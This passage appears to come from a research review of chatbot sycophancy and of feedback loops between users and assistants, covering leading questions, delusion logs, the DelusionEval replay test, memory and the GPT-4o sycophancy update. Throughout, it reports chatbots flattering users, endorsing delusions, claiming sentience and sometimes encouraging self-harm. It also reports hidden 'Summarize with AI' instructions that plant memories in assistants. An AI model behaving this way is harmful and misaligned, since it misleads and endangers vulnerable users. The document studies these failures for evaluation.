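The "right?" and "maybe?" versions turned the question into a statement, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" Many newer models agreed less with the "right?" version than with the neutral question. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less with "right?" but 14 points more with "maybe?", so it did not consistently resist leading questions. When users wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement averaged 24 points higher than with the neutral question and rose in 105 of the 106 models. No model answered consistently across all the ways users expressed the preference.

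The table also shows that there is no single neutral prompt. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by about 1, 7 or 17 points, depending on which neutral question Parikh compared it with. Anyone who assigns a causal share to a user's wording therefore has to say what the user would have written instead.

All these figures come from tasks with very short replies. A full answer can agree with part of what the user said and correct the rest, so the figures don't predict how often an assistant would mislead someone in an ordinary conversation. They are still good evidence that an opinion can change a model's verdict when the underlying question stays the same.

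### Selecting a topic and signalling a conclusion

Researchers should distinguish two ways a prompt can affect an answer. A prompt can select a topic, such as caffeine rather than sugar, and any competent answer would respect that choice. A prompt can also signal a conclusion the user wants, as when somebody adds that they are sure caffeine is harmless. A good answer need not follow that signal, because wanting something to be true doesn't make it more likely.

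To test whether an assistant's assessment depends on what the user seems to want to hear, researchers can keep the question and the facts in a prompt the same and change only the conclusion the user seems to prefer. If the assessment changes, the assistant is following that preference. Its tone can reasonably change, for example to be gentler with someone who is frightened.

The user may or may not put a signal in a prompt, but the system determines how strongly the reply follows it. In the four-cell example, the leading prompt added 2 points of harm with the firm assistant and 17 with the agreeable one.

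One reason to call this a property of the system is that different models respond differently to identical prompts, as the scores for Claude and Mistral show.

Second, the instructions given to a model can change its response. Bhalla and Gligorić had models work through five steps before answering debate questions, including what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite. When users sounded certain, this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score from 1.40 to 0.02. Part of the improvement may have come simply from letting the model reason before it answered. Telling models not to be sycophantic was much less reliable and made some of them worse.

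Third, training affects this tendency. Parikh tested versions of an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from successive stages of training. The effect of a stated preference rose from 19 to 42 points during a stage that taught the model to prefer some answers to others. Developers can also change the tendency between releases. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky describes people complaining that a new version is too sycophantic and OpenAI agreeing to change it.

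How strongly a model resisted "right?" depended partly on the wording of the neutral question. Models that resisted it most with one neutral question tended to resist it with the others too, but the correlations were imperfect (0.79 and 0.56).

### When a signal is also evidence

A user's opinion can contain information. If a nurse writes that a dose looks too high, an assistant should take that seriously even before the nurse explains why. In the experiments by Seo and colleagues, a correct opinion led the models to fix about 53% of their wrong answers, while an incorrect opinion led them to abandon about 20% of their right ones, averaged over nine subject areas. A model that ignored users' opinions completely would keep those right answers but miss the corrections.

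This makes the distinction harder to apply, but it still holds. The nurse's opinion is useful because of what nurses know, and it would be just as useful if the nurse hoped to be wrong. When someone who is afraid of hospitals says "I'm sure it's harmless", that may be mostly hope. An assistant often can't tell whether a user is speaking from knowledge or hope, but it can ask why the user is sure.

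Selecting a topic can also be harmful. A user who types "caffeine health risks" is asking for one side of a subject without claiming that caffeine is dangerous. An answer that lists only risks fits the request but could still leave the user with a distorted view. Leung and Urminsky tested a balanced chatbot that gave broader answers, and users didn't find them any less relevant. This suggests that an assistant can follow the chosen topic and still include other information the user needs.

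### Leading questions about treatment

Real health conversations contain both kinds of prompt. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 chatbot conversations from two large public datasets and used a language model to classify the users' 25,000 messages. Leading questions appeared in about 23% of the messages asking about treatment, and in about a third of the conversations that included a message about treatment. In a human check of 100 messages, 88% of the labels were correct.

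Their definition of a leading question is broad. For example, it includes asking whether a particular drug will work for a condition instead of asking which drug would be best. Such a question names a treatment but doesn't necessarily reveal what the user hopes to hear, since somebody whose doctor has just prescribed the drug might ask the same thing. The 23% therefore probably includes many prompts that only select a topic.

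Two clinicians then reviewed 75 of the leading questions to see whether they asked about inappropriate treatments. One identified 26 and the other 28. Both identified the same 18, and they disagreed about another 18. If the 18 they both identified are representative, roughly one treatment message in 20 was both leading and about an inappropriate treatment.

An answer can correct a user and still follow the request. In one example from Paruchuri and colleagues, a parent wanted to perform a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot correctly replied that only professionals should perform it, but then explained how to do it. The study didn't measure whether leading questions produced worse answers, and many of the replies came from models that are now old.

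### When users ask for one side

One objection to the distinction is that some users want one-sided text. A student preparing for a debate may need the best case for a position they don't hold, and a lawyer may want a draft that argues only for the client. An assistant that insisted on giving both sides would serve these users badly.

In these cases, the user sets the conclusion as part of the task. They aren't asking whether it is true, and they know that the text will leave out the other side. Writing the text isn't sycophancy, because the assistant makes no claim about what the evidence supports overall. The individual facts in it should still be true.

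A user can request one-sided text about a topic or ask what is true about it. The table applies this distinction to four invented prompts from a user with dizziness and shortness of breath, assuming that people with both symptoms need urgent care.

| Prompt | Conclusion it signals | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question: "What could cause these symptoms?" | None | Gives the main causes and advises urgent care |
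| Leading question: "It's just stress, right?" | The symptoms are harmless | Gives the same assessment and the same advice |
| One-sided essay: "Write an essay arguing that people go to hospital too readily." | People should go less often | Argues the case using true claims |
| Repeated demand after a correction: "You're wrong. Just tell me it's stress." | The symptoms are harmless | Keeps the advice unless the user adds a relevant fact |

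A user who asks the neutral question chooses only the topic. If the answer omits the advice to get urgent care, the user's wording did not encourage the omission.

The assistant should give the same advice for the leading question as for the neutral prompt. If the advice disappears, comparing the two responses measures how strongly the assistant follows the signal in the question. Parikh's results are a reason to try several wordings, because an assistant that gives the same advice despite "right?" may change it in response to "maybe?".

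The essay is the exception the objection describes, at least if the user wants it for a class. But the user has mentioned worrying symptoms, so they may be looking for reassurance. The assistant can write the essay and repeat, outside it, that this user should get urgent care. That would give the user the text they asked for without presenting it as medical advice.

The repeated demand is the closest of the four to a click, because the user has already seen the correction and is rejecting it. Someone who asks the leading question may never have come across the other view. The user's choice therefore explains more of what happens after a repeated demand, but the assistant still determines whether the correction stays in the next answer.

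Paruchuri and colleagues found that users who disagreed with a chatbot were about as likely to disagree again in their next step as to end the conversation. They note that these users may be trying to correct a real error or to make the chatbot agree with them. An assistant therefore should not treat every repeated objection as pressure. If a user asking about symptoms replies that a doctor examined them an hour ago and ruled out a blood clot, the assistant has good reason to reconsider, whereas "Just tell me it's stress" gives it no new information about the symptoms.

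## How answers and prompts shape each other within a conversation

From the second turn of a conversation on, a user's prompt is partly an effect of what the assistant wrote earlier. A user who types "You're wrong. Just tell me it's stress" is reacting to an answer, as is almost anyone who writes a second message. This is the third way in which chat breaks the split between exposure and engagement. The first two are that an answer can do harm before the user selects anything, and that the user's main choice comes before the answer.

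In a conversation that runs *U*₁, *A*₁, *U*₂, *A*₂, each *U* is a user's message and each *A* is an answer. Under the definitions used for search, *U*₂ is the user's choice, so a researcher isolating the system's effect would hold it constant. But if *A*₁ helped cause *U*₂, holding *U*₂ constant removes part of that effect. After ChatGPT had recommended rest, Winters wrote that people thought he was crazy for staying at home. Comparing how several assistants would answer that message ignores the possibility that he would never have written it if he had been using a different assistant.

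People also reword their searches after seeing the results, but in chat the model rereads the earlier messages, including its own, each time it replies. The answer *A*₁ can therefore affect the next answer, *A*₂, both directly, as part of the context, and by changing what the user writes next.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao's experiment with opinionated chatbots is good evidence that answers can change prompts. It is harder to tell how much this happens in ordinary use, where no experimenter controls what the chatbot writes.

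### Do narrow answers lead to narrow prompts?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, looked for such an effect in 234,839 real conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025. They converted each text into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts about similar things are close together. If **x**ᵢ is the position of one text and **x̄** is the average position of the whole set, the diversity of the set is the distance from the average to the text furthest from it:

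*D* = max ‖**x**ᵢ − **x̄**‖

They first took the prompts that a search engine could plausibly have answered, which made up 21% of the total, and ran a sample of them through Google. The top five Google results had a diversity of 1.052, compared with 1.027 for ChatGPT's answers. On creative topics, however, ChatGPT's answers were more diverse, at 1.190 compared with 1.114 for Google.

The gap of 0.025 is small. The measure pools the answers to many different questions, so it describes how widely ChatGPT's answers range as a whole, not how much variety each user saw. ChatGPT's fairly uniform style may also bring its answers closer together even when their content differs.

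Prompts became less diverse as conversations went on, with an average diversity score 4.6% lower at the 70th turn than at the start. The researchers read a sample of conversations and noticed that people's follow-up questions depended heavily on the previous answer. They then found that, holding the diversity of the current prompt constant, an answer one standard deviation more diverse was followed by a prompt that was 0.50% more diverse.

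Yu and colleagues describe the relationship between answers and later prompts as a feedback loop, but the data are only correlational. Someone planning a long trip may ask about trains, vaccinations and local food, get equally varied answers, and then ask about another topic. The answers would predict the person's next prompts even without influencing them. Holding one prompt constant removes only part of this problem, because a single prompt doesn't show everything the person plans to ask.

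Another weakness of the 4.6% fall is that few conversations last 70 turns, and the study doesn't report how many did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of people harmed by chatbots, and even there the median conversation had only 14 messages, or about seven from each side. In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025), participants had to look into a topic over at least five turns, and the median was five. Conversations that reach turn 70 probably differed from the others at the start, for example because the user was writing a novel or fixing a large program. The average could therefore fall even if nobody's prompts became narrower.

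Prompts that become narrower during a conversation aren't necessarily a problem. A person who starts with a vague question about a rash and ends with a precise one about an ointment has narrowed the conversation usefully.

### Why the order of messages can't show who led

An obvious way to study how prompts and answers affect each other is to check the log for who raised an idea first. The logs studied by Moore and colleagues suit this unusually well. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users, all of whom showed signs of delusional thinking. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time.

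The team developed 28 codes, which are labels for what a message does, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. Users and chatbots had separate codes, so the results measure each side's behavior separately. A language model applied the codes, and its labels matched the majority of human raters in 77.9% of the 560 checks. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

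The team then measured which kinds of messages tended to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it would claim or imply that it was sentient were 3.9 times the baseline.

The ratio doesn't establish that users lead and chatbots follow, because it could be large even if neither side had influenced the other. Romantic messages mostly occur in romantic conversations, so a romantic message from either side will usually have others before and after it, whereas the baseline also includes conversations about things like recipes and spreadsheets.

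Even when one side clearly comes first, there are several reasons why it may not have led:

- Both messages can have an earlier cause. The user may have brought the belief from a friend, a video or a previous conversation.
- The chatbot can express an idea that the user was about to reach anyway. Language models are good at predicting how a text will continue, so this may happen often. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it.
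- An earlier message may have mattered without receiving a code. A compliment on a user's physics theory isn't a delusion, but it may be the reason the user kept going.

The same problem applies to conversation length. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues don't claim to know which causes which, writing that such topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement".

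Logs are better at recording how the chatbot replied to a particular message. Two researchers confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The replies in this second group were dangerous whether the user or the chatbot had first turned the conversation toward self-harm.

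Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used a statistical model to get more out of the order of messages, with what appear to be nearly the same logs. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. Each earlier delusional message adds some influence, which then fades from turn to turn. For a message from the user, the prediction has the form

log-odds = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

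Here *α* is the person's baseline, *z*₁ is the influence built up by the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the influence built up by the user's own. Each *β* is the strength of the corresponding influence. The equation for the chatbot's messages has the same form.

In the table, the half-life is the number of turns it takes a message's influence to fall by half. The last column gives the average influence over all logs, in log-odds.

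| Influence | Strength (*β*) | Half-life | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 turns | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 turns | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 turns | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 turns | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, and the chatbot's influence on users was weaker but lasted longer. On average, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which nearly tripled the odds of another delusional message. This average is high partly because chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in only 15.3% of theirs, so there were more delusional messages from the chatbot to have an influence.

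The model fitted the logs much better than a version in which chatbots had no influence on users. Mehta and colleagues take this as support for a loop in which users and chatbots reinforce each other. They acknowledge that although a cause must come before its effect, that order alone doesn't prove causation. An experiment that tried to draw people into delusions would give stronger evidence of causation, but it would be unethical.

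The results call for caution especially because the model includes a baseline for each person but apparently not for each conversation. Suppose a man talks to ChatGPT about cosmic prophecies in one chat and about his tax return in another. In the first chat, delusional messages will predict more delusional messages simply because of the subject, and the model's estimate of influence may include this effect. The labels also describe what people wrote, which can differ from what they believed. The four numbers usefully summarize how these conversations tended to unfold, but they don't measure causal shares.

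### Replaying conversations with a different model

The chatbot's half of a conversation is much easier to experiment on, because a researcher can give the same messages to another model without putting anyone at risk. This is called a replay test. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built one, *DelusionEval*, from the logs of 18 users who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. It works as follows:

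1. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had shown one or more of 16 behaviors. Most are harmful, such as endorsing a delusion. Two are protective: discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence.
2. They gave the model under test the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, including the original chatbot's replies.
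3. The model wrote the next reply, and another language model, GPT-5.1, scored it for the behavior in question.
4. They discarded the new reply and moved on to the user's next message, again with the original conversation as the context.

The first column of results in the table combines four behaviors: endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, claiming impossible abilities, and using mystical themes such as "awakening". The next column covers only endorsing a delusion. A high figure is good only in the last column.

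| Source of the replies | Delusion-linked behavior | Endorses a delusion | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 0.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 50.3% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 59.8% | 25.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 85.4% | 28.0% |

When every model received the same user messages, the rate of delusion-linked behavior ranged from about 11% to 70% across models, so the users' words can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that the choice of model greatly affects the next reply, even when the user is already deep in a delusion. In the models with low rates, most of the remaining delusion-linked behavior was mystical language. GPT-5.4 mini almost never endorsed a delusion outright. Qwen3.5-9B also had a low overall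 rate but rarely discouraged self-harm, so a model that avoids one danger may still fail at another.

All of these models now have newer successors, and the order of the table may have changed since.

The GPT-4o figures show why the bottom row is not a fair baseline. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet its rate was only 50.3% when the researchers reran it on the same conversations, compared with 86.2% in the originals. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had deliberately picked conversations that went badly. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply half the time and a researcher keeps only those cases, the originals will score 100% and a rerun about 50%, even though the chatbot has not changed.

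They also mention that the original chatbots may have had instructions, memories or other context that the test left out. The experiment can't separate the effect of this missing context from the effect of selection. Either way, the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is better measured against the rerun, which puts it at about 35 percentage points, half of the 71 points from comparing GPT-5.4 with the originals. Even this comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-4o, since the selected conversations probably include many that were especially difficult for that model.

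The team also tested what happens when a model is given more of the earlier conversation. With 350 more earlier messages, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test on a short excerpt could therefore make a model look safer than it is for someone who has been talking to it for weeks. The samples behind the two percentages differ, because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add.

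It is also hard to separate the effect of the user's messages from that of the chatbot's, because the experiment added them together, in roughly equal numbers. The researchers checked whether the longer context mattered only because it contained more bad replies for the model to imitate. After they accounted for how common the behavior was in earlier replies, each additional 100 messages still raised delusion-linked behavior by about 4 points.

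*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of a model's own replies more directly, though with ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. A simulated user revealed each task bit by bit. The researchers then replayed the user's messages but replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, this improved the final score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

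Although the average effect was small, some individual replies had large effects. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, the researchers replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. Most replacements made no difference, but 63.7% of the conversations contained at least one reply that improved the result when replaced. Some of those improvements would have happened by chance, since the team tried several replacements per conversation and a model can do better on a second attempt. In a check with one of the models, however, editing a reply helped more than rerunning the conversation. A chatbot's earlier words can therefore affect its later ones even when the user's messages stay the same, which makes the self-influence in the delusion logs more believable.

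Neither test includes a user who reacts to the tested model's replies. In DelusionEval, a model might gently explain that it isn't sentient, and the person might have felt relieved, argued or closed the app, but the next message is still what the person wrote to the original chatbot. Li and colleagues keep the model's new replies as the conversation continues, so a user may thank it for something that is no longer in the conversation. They state that their results "exclude later user adaptation".

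A replay can also put a model in a situation that it would rarely reach on its own. GPT-5.4 had to continue conversations in which another chatbot had been declaring its love for weeks. If GPT-5.4 had been there from the beginning, many of those conversations might never have reached that point. A model that encourages users more than the original chatbot did might instead have led them further than the recorded messages go.

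### One conversation, several different answers

An invented example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. It uses the four harm rates from earlier. With a firm assistant, the rate is 2% for a neutral prompt and 4% for a leading one. With an agreeable assistant, the rates are 3% and 20%.

Every user starts with the same neutral question, gets an answer, then writes a second prompt and gets a second answer. Half of the second prompts are leading when the first answer was agreeable, perhaps because the user feels the assistant is on their side, compared with a tenth when it was firm. The harm depends on the second prompt and the second answer, according to the four rates, so the first answer affects harm only by influencing the second prompt.

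With an agreeable assistant throughout, the harm rate is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 3% = 11.5%

and with a firm assistant throughout it is

0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.2%

The researchers could also change the assistant halfway through the conversation, which gives four combinations.

| First answer | Second answer | Second prompts that are leading | Final harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Agreeable | 50% | 11.5% |
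| Agreeable | Firm | 50% | 3.0% |
| Firm | Agreeable | 10% | 4.7% |
| Firm | Firm | 10% | 2.2% |

The users' causal share of the harm can't be read from the agreeable assistant's logs alone. When harmed users are sorted by their last prompt, 10 of the 11.5 points of harm come from conversations with a leading prompt, so 87% of the harm looks user-led. That figure describes the logs correctly, but with the firm assistant, the same calculation gives 0.4 of 2.2 points, or 18%. The users are the same people in both cases, so the share falls because the company changed its assistant.

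A replay test keeps the first answer and the second prompt and changes only the last reply. The result is 3.0%, a reduction of 8.5 points. This measures the effect of a firm reply at the end of a conversation that an agreeable assistant had already influenced.

Using the firm assistant from the beginning lowers the rate by 9.3 points, to 2.2%. The additional 0.8 points come from people who never write a leading prompt because the first answer was different. A company deciding which assistant to release needs this comparison, which a replay can't provide.

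In this direction, the replay comes close to the right answer, but it does much worse when the recorded conversations come from the firm assistant and the company wants to test an agreeable one. The replay then gives a harm rate of 4.7%, although the agreeable assistant would cause harm in 11.5% of conversations. The recorded prompts are mostly neutral because the firm assistant influenced them. A company that tests a new model on conversations with a safer old one could therefore miss most of the increase in harm.

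Fresh and Shin (2026) name these comparisons in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*. A policy effect is the effect of deploying one system instead of another, which here is 11.5% against 2.2%. A message effect is the effect of changing one message while holding the earlier conversation fixed, which here is 11.5% against 3.0%. The two effects measure different things, so neither is the "true" effect of the assistant.

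Real logs are harder to interpret than this example because real users are not all alike. Fresh and Shin imagine researchers assigning a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation and the troll escalates it. If the troll later has a lower opinion of democracy, the rude conversation may have caused this, or the troll may have felt that way already. Likewise, people who write leading prompts about their health may be more frightened than others and more likely to avoid a hospital whatever the assistant writes.

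The proposed solution is to randomise a single reply during a live conversation. At a chosen turn, software picks one of several acceptable replies at random, and the conversation then continues normally. In the invented example, randomising the first answer would show that this answer changes the share of leading prompts from 10% to 50%. Unlike a replay, this method includes the user's reaction. The result applies only to the kinds of conversation in which the researchers intervened. They also couldn't ethically include a reply that they expected to reinforce somebody's delusion, but they could still compare two safe replies, such as a plain correction and a reply that starts with a question about why the user is sure.

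### Should researchers study the loop instead?

If the user and the assistant keep influencing each other, it may seem better to stop dividing outcomes between them and study the feedback loop, as Stray, Thorburn and Bengani proposed for recommender systems.

They suggested a series of experiments on real users, each lasting perhaps six months. To test for a push towards violent extremism, for example, a browser extension could secretly engage with extreme videos on a user's behalf and record how the recommendations change. A second experiment would change which videos people see and then survey their sympathy for violence. A third would track what those people choose to watch afterwards. All three would use the same measures so that their results could be combined. Stray and colleagues reviewed the existing research and found some evidence for each link, often with small effects, but no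 study that had demonstrated a complete loop on a real platform.

Small average effects may be misleading for two reasons. A system could have a large effect on a few people and hardly any on the rest, or its effects could build up slowly. Both seem relevant to delusions, which are rare and often develop over months. An experiment with a few hundred healthy volunteers and one short conversation would probably miss such effects.

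The proposal fits chat well in some respects. Prompts replace clicks, answers replace recommendations, and a single log contains both. The log still doesn't record what people think, so researchers would have to ask them. The loop also needs another link for chat, because earlier answers affect later ones directly through the context. In the recommender version, what the platform showed yesterday affects today's recommendations only if the user reacted to it.

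Even though answers and prompts shape each other, researchers still need to record exposure and engagement separately. To estimate how strongly prompts affect answers, they have to change the prompt while holding the assistant fixed, and to estimate the reverse effect, they have to change the answer and record what the user does. They couldn't estimate either effect from a single measure of how delusional a conversation is, because it would combine exposure with engagement.

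Calling an interaction a loop, or saying that the two sides "reinforced each other", can also hide how large each side's effect is. In the two-turn example, both sides contribute to the harm. Replacing the assistant would remove 9.3 of the 11.5 points, and eliminating users' leading prompts would remove 8.5. As with a single answer, the two reductions add up to more than the total, so they aren't shares of it.

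Some harms happen in a single turn, without a loop. For example, a person asks about the dose of a medicine, gets a wrong number and takes that dose. The earlier comparison of prompts and assistants is enough for such cases.

The loop is most useful for deciding where to intervene. Mehta and colleagues note that existing tests mostly check whether a chatbot avoids writing something harmful, and recommend also testing whether it can recover after doing so. DelusionEval already does this in a way, since each model has to respond to a history full of bad replies. A developer can use such a test to train an assistant to correct its own earlier mistakes without first finding out whether the user or the assistant started the delusion.

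## How users' past choices enter later answers through memory and training

A conversation can influence an assistant's answers after it ends through two slower processes, memory and training on ratings. Memory brings a user's past statements into that user's later conversations, while training lets many users' preferences affect the answers everyone gets. In both cases, past engagement affects later exposure, much as it did when Facebook ranked stories partly by a person's earlier clicks.

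Memory is closer to what Pariser feared, because it adapts answers to one person, who can't easily tell what it changed. Joshi (2024) warned in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* that assistants built to please could isolate people in a "filter bubble of one".

### Advice from an assistant that knows the user

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 students at US colleges for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Each student had one continuous conversation with GPT 4.1 Mini, asking whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, and sent 90 messages on average.

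The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, then had five models give advice on ten everyday conflicts, such as whether it was wrong to ask a friend to wear a hairnet while cooking. The researchers had adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts in which the community judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o labelled the replies and matched the majority of three human raters in 81.5% of 300 checks.

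Each model gave advice without context and then with three kinds of context: unrelated chats that ChatGPT had generated, the student's own chats, and a memory profile that software had distilled from those chats. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Changes in brackets weren't statistically significant.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Unrelated chats | Student's own chats | Memory profile |
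|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−1) | (+2) | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | (−6) |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | (+5) | (+3) |

The changes for the students' chats and profiles come from a regression and strictly apply only to students who were neither men nor liberal. Weighting the regression's other terms by the makeup of the participants gives an increase of about 42 points for Gemini with a memory profile, from 30% to just over 70%. The Llama figures for chats are less certain because the model produced gibberish for many of the long contexts, which the researchers had to exclude.

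A memory profile contains less information than the chats it summarises, yet it had a much larger effect than the chats on Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini. This may be because each profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information about the student. They could have tested this by giving a model a stranger's profile with the same instruction. If the instruction is the main cause, it would be wrong to attribute the effect of memory mainly to the user's past, because the operator wrote the instruction.

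Most of the extra agreement doesn't seem to have depended on who the student was. Unrelated chats raised it in three of the models. Students rated how well two of the models understood their personality, and a better understanding made no reliable difference to agreement. This doesn't fit well with Pariser's filter bubble, in which different people get different things.

GPT 5.1 didn't become reliably more sycophantic when given either the students' chats or their profiles, so memory doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic. All five models now have successors. Outsiders can't test the companies' memory features through an API, so the researchers had to build their own memory software, which may work differently from ChatGPT's.

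Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on five datasets in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They found that personalisation increased the models' emotional alignment with users, but its effect on the models' independence of judgment varied by role.

### Mirroring a user's politics

An assistant can adopt a user's outlook without agreeing with the user. For example, it can describe a tax policy to a conservative user the way a conservative would, without telling them that they are right. Jain and colleagues call this "perspective sycophancy". It resembles a filter bubble more than general agreement does, because what the assistant adds depends on the user's views.

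To measure it, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or inflation. Each student saw one answer written with their own chats as context and one written without them, in random order, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each answer reflected their political views. The students also rated how accurately each model could describe those views.

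On average, the chats made no significant difference to how closely a model's explanations matched a student's politics. But the better a model had inferred those politics, the closer the match. Compared with a model that inferred nothing, a model with a "very accurate" understanding scored about 0.4 points higher on this match for Claude and 0.25 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Claude described the politics of 45% of students at least somewhat accurately, and GPT 4.1 Mini did so for 71%, although few of the students' chats were about politics.

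Students gave the two answers different ratings 48% of the time. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that people notice the effect of context, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the differences may be chance. One answer about election integrity proposed voter identification and the other proposed paper ballots, and a model might well have proposed two different policies without any context. To show how much of the 48% is chance, the study would need ratings of two answers that were both generated without context.

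The students didn't ask for political tailoring. Someone who asks for help with an email and a budget has engaged with the assistant, but hasn't chosen a slant for its answers on immigration. People who use feeds may also not realise how their clicks affect later stories, but a click on a political article at least concerns politics.

### What users can see and delete

*Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) reports that researchers examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request from the user, although companies tell users that they control what an assistant remembers. About 28% of the 2,050 memories contained information that European privacy law classes as sensitive.

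The 96% figure means that memory reflects the system's choices as well as users' choices. Users wrote the original messages, but the system selected which details would affect later answers. This doesn't mean that users objected to those memories, and many people probably like not having to repeat themselves.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that assistants sometimes brought back memories users had deleted, though companies say users can delete memories at any time. Companies other than the assistant's maker can also add memories. Microsoft's security researchers found that 31 companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons that told assistants to remember the companies as trusted sources or to recommend their products first. A user who clicks such a button has chosen a summary but may get slanted recommendations weeks later.

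Even a complete list of memories wouldn't show how they changed a particular answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that interfaces indicate which stored details each answer used. Users can also compare answers by asking the same question several times with memory on and several times with it off. If OpenAI still has the model and the stored notes, the same comparison could test the claim by Winters' lawyers that memories of his faith affected the medical replies.

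CJR noted in April 2026 that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the news and news sources that assistants present. The experiments on advice and policy explanations therefore can't show whether two people who ask about the same event get different facts.

### How a liked reply becomes a reward

Training affects people who have turned memory off, and even people using an assistant for the first time. The process is roughly this:

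1. People rate replies, for example by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by picking the better of two.
2. The company turns these ratings into a reward, which is a score for a reply. A common way is to train a second model to predict how people would rate it.
3. The assistant's model writes replies to many prompts, and software scores each one.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring replies and less likely to write low-scoring ones.

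If people rate agreeable replies even slightly higher on average, training on those ratings rewards agreement, even if no rater was thinking about it. The trained model then agrees with users more, including on subjects that no rater asked about.

Companies usually combine several rewards. The list in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) includes whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Their relative weights affect what the model learns. In a simplified form, if *Q* is a score for quality, *L* is the share of users who like the reply and *w* is the weight on liking, the reward is

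*R* = (1 − *w*)*Q* + *wL*

Suppose a firm reply has a quality of 0.9 and half of users like it, while an agreeable reply has a quality of 0.6 and 80% of users like it. With *w* at 0.4, the firm reply scores higher, 0.74 against 0.68. With *w* at 0.6, the agreeable reply scores higher, 0.72 against 0.66. Users' opinions are the same in both cases, so the company's choice of weight determines which reply the training favours.

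### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it could end up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 to reduce the problem and started restoring the previous version the next day.

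The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. If OpenAI is right, the changes interacted, as in the four-cell example, and testing them one at a time would have missed the effect.

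Users' preferences also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly."

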